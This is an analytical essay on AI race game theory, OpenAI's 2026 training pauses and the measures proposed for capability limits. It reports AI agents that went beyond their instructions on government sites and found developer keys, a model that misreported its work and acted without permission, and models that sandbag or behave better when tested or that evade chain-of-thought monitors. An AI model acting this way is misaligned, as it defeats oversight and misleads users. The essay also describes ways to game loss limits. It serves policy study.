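The thresholds are more sensitive to the value of winning. One reader of the post objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a personal benefit far larger than any national one. If winning were worth 50 to that leader and joint restraint were still worth 6, the leader would do better to race against a patient rival at any risk below 44/150, or 29%.

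### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Nobody knows p, so each side acts on its own estimate. Suppose A thinks both risks are 10% and B thinks they are 2%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects −5.5 from racing and −10 from holding back. A would gladly have kept an agreement, but because B is less worried, A joins a race it regards as a disaster.

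Showing B that A will comply wouldn't persuade B to do the same, since B would race against a compliant rival. Evidence about the danger or a penalty might. A government that sees no risk at all could be even harder to persuade. It expects a payoff of 5 from a joint race in this game, so it prefers the race if it values joint restraint at only 4. Carlsmith considers an actor with that preference a worse problem than a prisoner's dilemma, because it wouldn't want an agreement even if everyone were sure to keep it.

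Trump's position in September 2026 was close to this. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers but thinks the fears are overblown. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and described calls to slow down as attempts to stop a country that leads China "by a lot".

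Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that governments' estimates are moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 pause letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it is a better measure of general concern than of what the leaders who would sign a treaty currently believe.

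Two sides can also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Suppose A thinks its own superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and B's would do so 20% of the time, and only the winner's system matters. A still prefers joint restraint, with a payoff of 6, to racing alone, with a payoff of 4.5. But A's payoff is now −20 if it holds back while B races, compared with −7.75 if both race. A would have to be 89% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. If B believes the reverse, it needs the same assurance about A, and both may race to keep the other's system from winning.

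*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a trap of this kind the Saviour's Trap. The paper derives it from differing beliefs and suggests that unequal investment in safety research could also produce it. If so, the developer that has done the most safety work may feel the most justified in racing.

### How much care competing teams take

Developers in a race also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures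 the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it on average. But its AI is now riskier, which matters only if the team wins, and that happens one time in n. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

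s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

What teams know about one another also matters. If every capability is public, the leader needs only enough of a margin to discourage the second team, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, but one with a rival just behind takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

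| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, because teams that don't know they are in a close race have less reason to take risks. The other results have exceptions. When μ is only 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk for two teams is 42% if they know each other's capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

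The model supports having fewer frontier projects, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But a merger would concentrate capability in the way others fear, and the model cannot account for that harm. Its result about information also seems to be an argument against openness between rivals, but inspectors can confirm compliance with a limit without revealing how close each laboratory is to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

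A more serious limitation is the payoff assigned to disaster. At full enmity, a team gets 0 whether a rival succeeds or everyone suffers a disaster, so it has no more reason to avoid disaster than to avoid losing. In the two-developer game above, disaster is far worse than losing, which is why restraint can be stable there.

### Later models of the race

Later researchers changed different parts of the 2013 model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the effect of companies promising in advance to share very large profits. Such a promise makes losing less painful, which is what lower enmity means in the model. For five teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity cut the risk in the table from 67% to 45%.

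Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the 2013 model doesn't explain why teams invest in racing at all. In their own model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic game assumes that exactly one of them will certainly develop AGI, so it is useful for studying pacing but doesn't cover a lasting ban, under which nobody would build it.

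*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds risks that build up over time and that every country shares, such as misuse and proliferation. These risks could make cooperation on non-proliferation worthwhile for countries that would otherwise compete.

Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses first has none. The results depend on C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. If two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, both race when C is below about 1.6, and both pause whatever the other does when C is above 8.9. Between those thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. If they are twice as uncertain about the technology,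 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither can be confident that racing would win.

A lead makes the state ahead more willing to pause and the state behind less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once C is above about 1.4. The trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. In that range, a restriction is most likely to fail because of the trailing state.

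Restraint would be harder than it looks in the model, where a pause removes all of the risk and the state that pauses can still win safely afterwards. Real safety research might take years and still leave some danger. In Carlsmith's example, a 10% chance of extinction remains even if neither side rushes.

### Repeated choices, cheating and factions

Developers make many choices on the way to superintelligence and can respond to each other's earlier ones. Suppose A and B play the 2% game repeatedly, and after any breach both race in every later round. A defector gains 1.8 once and then loses 3.1 in each later round. Joint restraint is stable if the chance of another round is at least 1.8/4.9, or about 37%. The threat of retaliation could deter a breach over a single training run or product release. It fails if one breach could lead to a decisive strategic advantage or a catastrophe, since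 neither leaves a later round for retaliation. The threat is therefore weakest close to superintelligence, when the parties most need it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested such choices in a repeated two-player game. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who made more progress won a prize. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, as Roussel and colleagues' analysis of the weaker state would predict. But unsafe development also paid more in every round, and only players who won or tied risked a setback. Neither player's choice could ruin the other, so the experiment tests competitive pressure without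 the shared danger that would give real rivals a reason to stop.

The trailing state may also have so little chance of catching up that cheating isn't worth the risk. In the 2013 model, the second team stops cutting safety once the gap is large enough. Lengthening the lead could therefore make the rival more likely to cheat at first and less likely later, but no model gives the size of lead at which that change would occur between real countries.

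A side can also cheat in secret. In the 2% game, it gets 7.8 if the cheating stays hidden, but 2.9 if the other side finds out in time and races too, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 37%. In the 10% game, cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody ever finds out. Inspections would still be useful there, because each side needs to know that the other sees the danger and is holding back. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race among many teams in which unsafe teams can be exposed. Unsafe teams work faster and take a larger share of the market, but nobody uses the products of any that are caught, and they earn nothing that round.

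States also don't make decisions as single players. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may choose what helps the party now over what helps the country later. A laboratory or military service could keep racing while the government promises restraint, particularly if its own leaders would gain most of the benefits and share the danger with everyone else. But a government can punish companies under its authority that race, so a prisoner's dilemma between two American laboratories is easier to escape than one between two countries. Roussel and colleagues expect additional countries to make a moratorium harder to sustain. They leave out a middle option, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety, though they suspect it would be the best choice in some circumstances.

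### OpenAI's restraint in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped parts of its work several times in 2026 while its competitors were free to continue. First, in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In August, it moved a model called Astra to more secure facilities after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, though smaller ones continued.

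Anthropic didn't follow with a pause of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough to make a pause unnecessary. Its decision is hard to read as simple defection, because a company that believes its own risk is lower has less reason to stop, as A does when it trusts its own system more than B's. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

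Three weeks later, on 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, that training had restarted with tighter security and no internet access.

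During the pause, OpenAI also gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported by Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company turned to making later models safer.

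The best figures on what is lost through restraint come from August. In the week after Astra's move to secure facilities, the computing power given to models of its class fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person that month than in any other since tracking began in January 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute was reallocated rather than left unused. The restriction still achieved its purpose of reducing work on the most dangerous models, cutting it by more than half. But if the freed chips help researchers build the next generation sooner, restricting one class of models delays the frontier less than the 59.2% drop suggests.

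September's pause covered more of the company's work and was probably harder to bear. OpenAI says it suffered a real competitive disadvantage. Shelving GPT-6.1 left it without a better model for demanding tasks and for writing, but customers still had recent models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two companion models, Sol and Luna, the week before.

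OpenAI also stood to benefit from the decision itself. A model that lies about its work is a worse product, and its maker pays for the resulting lawsuits and lost customers. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Experts interviewed by the Russian business news site BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that the company would give its competitors time and suspected a public relations motive. These benefits make holding back worth more to OpenAI than it is in the two-developer game.

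Neither Condon nor Beaumont reports a competitor halting its training in response to the September pause. Anthropic's delays came in November, but the heads of several laboratories had endorsed a slower pace before OpenAI stopped, so the order of events doesn't show that one company's restraint caused another's.

It is even harder to tell whether a competitor gained. OpenAI's customers could keep using its existing models, so a four-week training pause would affect its position mainly through later releases. Measuring the loss would require knowing what OpenAI would have built without the pause and what its competitors built privately during it.

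The episodes are evidence against the claim that no leading developer will ever slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that one would let a rival win. A company with a short lead, or with other uses for its chips, can stop for a few weeks without expecting to lose the race. There was no treaty that anyone could break in secret, and nobody thought superintelligence would arrive during those four weeks. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. If it stayed paused while a competitor overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that a developer can accept losing its place.

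## What a limit would be measured by, and how long it would hold

Developers can't keep to a shared limit, or tell whether a rival has broken it, unless they can measure what it restricts. Capability has no agreed unit, so every proposal uses a proxy. The main proxies are the compute used in training, pretraining loss, scores on tests of the finished model, and the share of AI research that AI systems do.

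| Yardstick | What it measures | When inspectors can check it | How a developer can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Work that goes into making a model | Before and during training | Use better methods, leave some stages out of the count, or spend more compute when running the model |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts text before later training | At the end of pretraining | Make the model look worse at prediction, or rely on reinforcement learning |
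| Tests of finished models | How well a model does chosen tasks | After training | Submit a weak version, or train the model to underperform |
| AI's share of AI research | How far development depends on AI | Continuously, inside the company | Change what counts as human work |

Checks made later in a model's development reveal more about it but prevent less. An inspector can stop an oversized training run before it begins, but by the time anyone tests a finished model, its developer can already use it in secret and a spy can steal it.

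### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Without seeing the model or its data, a regulator who knows how many chips a company has can work out the largest run it could complete.

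A model's measured compute depends on what the regulator counts. A company could divide the training among several runs and report only the last. It could also have a large model write training text for a smaller one and leave out the large model's compute. A rule can count all the compute that contributed to a model, but inspectors then need records that go back through earlier models.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, set two thresholds. States would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The draft also banned human-level AI regardless of compute, but nobody could measure that capability directly, so the thresholds gave inspectors something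 they could check. Miotti and Wasil expected better methods to make smaller training runs dangerous, and wanted states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold for the ban. MIRI's draft two years later used the same threshold for its ban, although by Miotti and Wasil's reasoning it should have fallen by then.

Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate at which a system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Without the second limit, a developer could make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished model far more compute. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre thinks these caps would probably prevent a runaway superintelligence but would not reliably prevent AGI, so he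 adds strict legal liability and licensing for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

Current laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but don't cap how much anyone can use. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

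### How quickly a compute cap weakens

Suppose a cap allows K FLOP, and better methods let developers get the same result with g times less compute each year. After t years, a run at the cap does work that would originally have taken

K × gᵗ FLOP.

With a cap K of 10²⁵ and threefold annual improvement, the effective limit would be 3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 9 × 10²⁵ after two and 2.7 × 10²⁶ after three. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by three every year, lowering it to 3.3 × 10²⁴, then 1.1 × 10²⁴, then 3.7 × 10²³.

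Threefold improvement a year is an older estimate, and progress in 2026 may have been faster. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that one batch of new pretraining methods in 2026 gave about a threefold saving. The table shows what happens if developers find one, two or three improvements of that size each year.

| Threefold improvements per year | What a 10²⁵ FLOP run is worth after three years | Cap needed by then to hold capability still | Time for a fixed cap to weaken tenfold |
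|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| Two | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²² | 13 months |
| Three | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 8 months |

Other measurements also suggest that progress has sped up, but they combine the effects of better methods and more compute, so they don't give g directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

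On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. California's threshold, which Anthropic had supported as a starting point, would miss many of these models if the law used no other test. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. But a tenfold reduction offsets only about two years of progress at the slowest rate in the table, and about eight months at the fastest.

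backslashN adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, so Anthropic didn't simply leave those stages out. Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most" models, which leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, strong models now need less compute than many treaty proposals assumed, and a secret project would need fewer chips.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. If he is right, a cap at that level might restrain nobody. Developers would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A regulator could instead limit the total compute a company uses for research, but that would restrict safety research too unless the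 rule exempted it.

Extra compute at run time weakens a training cap further. As a rough rule, giving a model 1,000 times as much compute to work on a problem helps about as much as training it with 100 times as much. If r is the increase in run-time compute, the value of a run at the cap becomes

K × gᵗ × r^(2/3).

After three years of threefold annual improvements, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would be worth 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a thousandfold increase in run-time compute would raise that to 2.7 × 10²⁸. The gain from run-time compute varies by task, and longer thinking doesn't help with some problems. The developer also has to pay for the extra compute every time it uses the model, so few customers would get that much. A company could more easily afford it for a few hundred important research problems.

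Aguirre's rate limit addresses this directly, but his starting figure is high, equal to the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so a system at the limit could produce 500 million tokens a second, enough to run millions of copies at reading speed. A regulator who wanted to prevent automated AI research would need a much lower limit.

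### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss automatically reflects better methods, because it falls when a new technique makes a model better at predicting text, even if the developer used no more compute.

To calculate a model's perplexity, the developer gives the model text it wasn't trained on and records the probability it assigned to each piece that came next. The penalty for each piece is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a model gave three successive pieces probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely pieces. A better model might give the same pieces probabilities of 50%, 50% and 25%, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

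Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

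Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, which show a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month is at 0.732. Another drop of that size would bring OpenAI to about 0.703, just above the range where it expects new abilities, so a limit meant to come before them would have to take effect soon.

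Loss has several advantages as a measure of capability. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number. Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, which then no longer distinguishes between them, but they can keep getting better at predicting text. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they can use it to identify a model that could become a capable agent before anyone has turned it into one.

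The warning is vague, however, because developers can forecast the loss a larger training run will reach but can't reliably forecast what a model with that loss will be able to do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Choosing 0.70 as a limit would therefore be partly a guess.

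### Comparing loss between companies

A model's loss is its average penalty per piece of text, and each company divides text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 50, their models' losses are 1 and 2. Loss also depends on the text chosen, because computer code is usually easier to predict than a novel.

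These differences can be large. On Anthropic's scale, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, less than half that of OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026. Claude 1 was far weaker, so the two companies must be measuring different things.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this problem is easy to solve, because an independent body could prepare one set of texts for everyone. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did something similar with open-weight models. He adjusted the scores to remove the effect of how each model divides text, and tried web pages, code and a mixture of other material. His main results barely depended on which he used. This partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's curve, that newer models might look better because their developers trained them on more code.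 The independent body would have to keep its texts secret, though, since a company could otherwise train on them or avoid anything like them.

### Similar losses, different capabilities

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He reported that some models with almost the same loss have very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index.

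| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses but are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have barely slowed that progress.

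The comparison is weaker evidence about the future, because loss began to fall quickly again in 2026 and a limit imposed now would restrict something developers are actively improving. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's examples are evidence only against a limit based solely on loss.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look bad at prediction while remaining just as useful. According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes several ways to do this. A developer could change how it shrinks the training adjustments near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or format its training data differently from the test text. Any of these could raise the loss without harming the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the manipulation would cost the company almost nothing.

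Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any piece of text containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that switched to predicting several pieces of text at once and could claim a legitimate technical reason. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train suspect models a little further to see whether hidden ability reappears.

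### When a cap on pretraining pushes developers into reinforcement learning

Developers spend compute and researchers' time where they expect the largest improvement. If a limit prevents them from improving pretraining, they have reason to move those resources to the stages it doesn't cover. Kaplan expects developers to start with smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much more intensive reinforcement learning. They could include ordinary text prediction in that later stage, so part of pretraining would continue but be labeled reinforcement learning.

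Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted an equation that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress came from something other than lower loss, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

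If the same proportion applied to frontier companies, a fixed limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers would take about 35 months instead of 18 to reach a level of capability 20 points away. The delay would be useful, but they would still reach that level eventually.

Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over to closed models, particularly once a cap made every company look for gains elsewhere. That extra effort could make progress faster than he estimates. But reinforcement learning may be running out of gains that take little compute. Developers began with very little of it, so they could multiply the amount many times without using much compute, and they can't do that once it takes as much compute as pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers,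 which could then get around the cap.

Kaplan's other concern is that the shift would make AI less safe, because models can learn to exploit flawed tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks in reinforcement learning, and faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four models that had the same round of post-training. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. He takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training.

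Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was in a test, so its low score may partly reflect better behaviour when tested. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. Many safety checks rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. He considers intensive reinforcement learning on a capped base the greater risk.

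A cap would also let researchers accumulate better pretraining methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. If someone leaked those methods, or a company broke the limit, capability could quickly reach the level it would have had without the cap. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They support a loss limit even without that restriction, because the delay is valuable in itself and companies could amend the rules as they learned how people evade them.

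### Tests of finished models

Tests on a finished model directly measure the capabilities that the other yardsticks are used to predict, and they capture the combined effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and run-time compute. Kaplan would use a broad capability index, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He argues that a company would find it harder to cheat on these measures than on loss, because it could lower its score only by making its product worse or lying about the results.

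A company under a limit could also submit its model in a weak configuration. Scores depend on how long the model may think, which tools it can use and how carefully the tester writes the instructions. For Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but could test OpenAI's only in their public versions. That is reasonable for a blog post, but a regulator would need full access and time to find the best configuration. The model might also underperform without the company's involvement, if it recognised the test and had some goal that a low score would serve.

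Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. At Epoch AI's estimated trend of 16.6 points a year, that range covers about five months of progress. A company whose model is just above a limit could plausibly claim it is below. Regulators could require the top of the range to stay under the limit, but some harmless models would then fail.

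Inspectors also have to test unreleased models. Kaplan's figures include three that Anthropic used only internally, with scores of 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The best model it had released, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If Anthropic's index follows the same trend as Epoch AI's, the November model was about five months ahead of anything customers could use.

Companies can discover sooner what a dangerous model can do by testing partly trained versions and using pretraining loss to decide when extra tests are necessary. Kaplan would keep loss for this kind of early warning and combine tests with Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would give evaluators time to examine a new model.

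### The share of AI research done by AI

A limit aimed at recursive self-improvement could measure the process itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Lorica thinks AI's share of development and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

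Small changes in this share can matter more as it approaches 100%. Suppose AI does a fraction s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. A measurement error of five percentage points hardly matters when the share is low, but it could hide a doubling in speed when the share is near 100%. Actual gains would be smaller, because experiments still take time and compute however quickly AI writes the code.

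There is no obvious way to measure how much of a company's work AI does. AI might write 95% of the code while people choose every experiment, or write half the code and make most of the decisions. A limit on AI's share would also give companies a reason to keep people involved in name only, for example by having an engineer approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them. Evaluators could look at how often people reject or alter what AI proposes, and how long they spend reviewing it. They would need access to the company's internal records, which a foreign government might regard as spying.

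Measuring AI's share of research can't replace a limit on capability. A company could have people do most of the research and still build a very dangerous model, only more slowly. But when AI's share rises, regulators have reason to review their other limits more often, because a compute cap becomes less effective sooner when methods improve faster.

### Limits on capability growth in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

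The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that applies only at release still lets a company use a stronger model internally, as Anthropic was doing in November. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

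Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress wrote a compute threshold into such a law, threefold annual improvement would make the threshold about five times weaker by the time enforcement began. With two threefold improvements a year, it would be 27 times weaker. A regulator with the power to revise the threshold could correct for this if it could measure progress quickly enough to choose the new number.

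## Whether a breach would be seen and stopped

A regulator that has chosen the right limit must still find out who is exceeding it. It can demand records from domestic companies and send in inspectors. Rival governments have no such power over each other, so most plans for checking compliance start with AI chips, which are physical objects that every frontier developer needs.

### AI chips and enriched uranium

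*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model on thousands of chips to enriching uranium in thousands of centrifuges. A few chips or centrifuges are harmless, so inspectors can concentrate on large collections of them.

Chips suit this kind of control because inspectors can count them, developers need them in bulk and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. In this respect, chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine.

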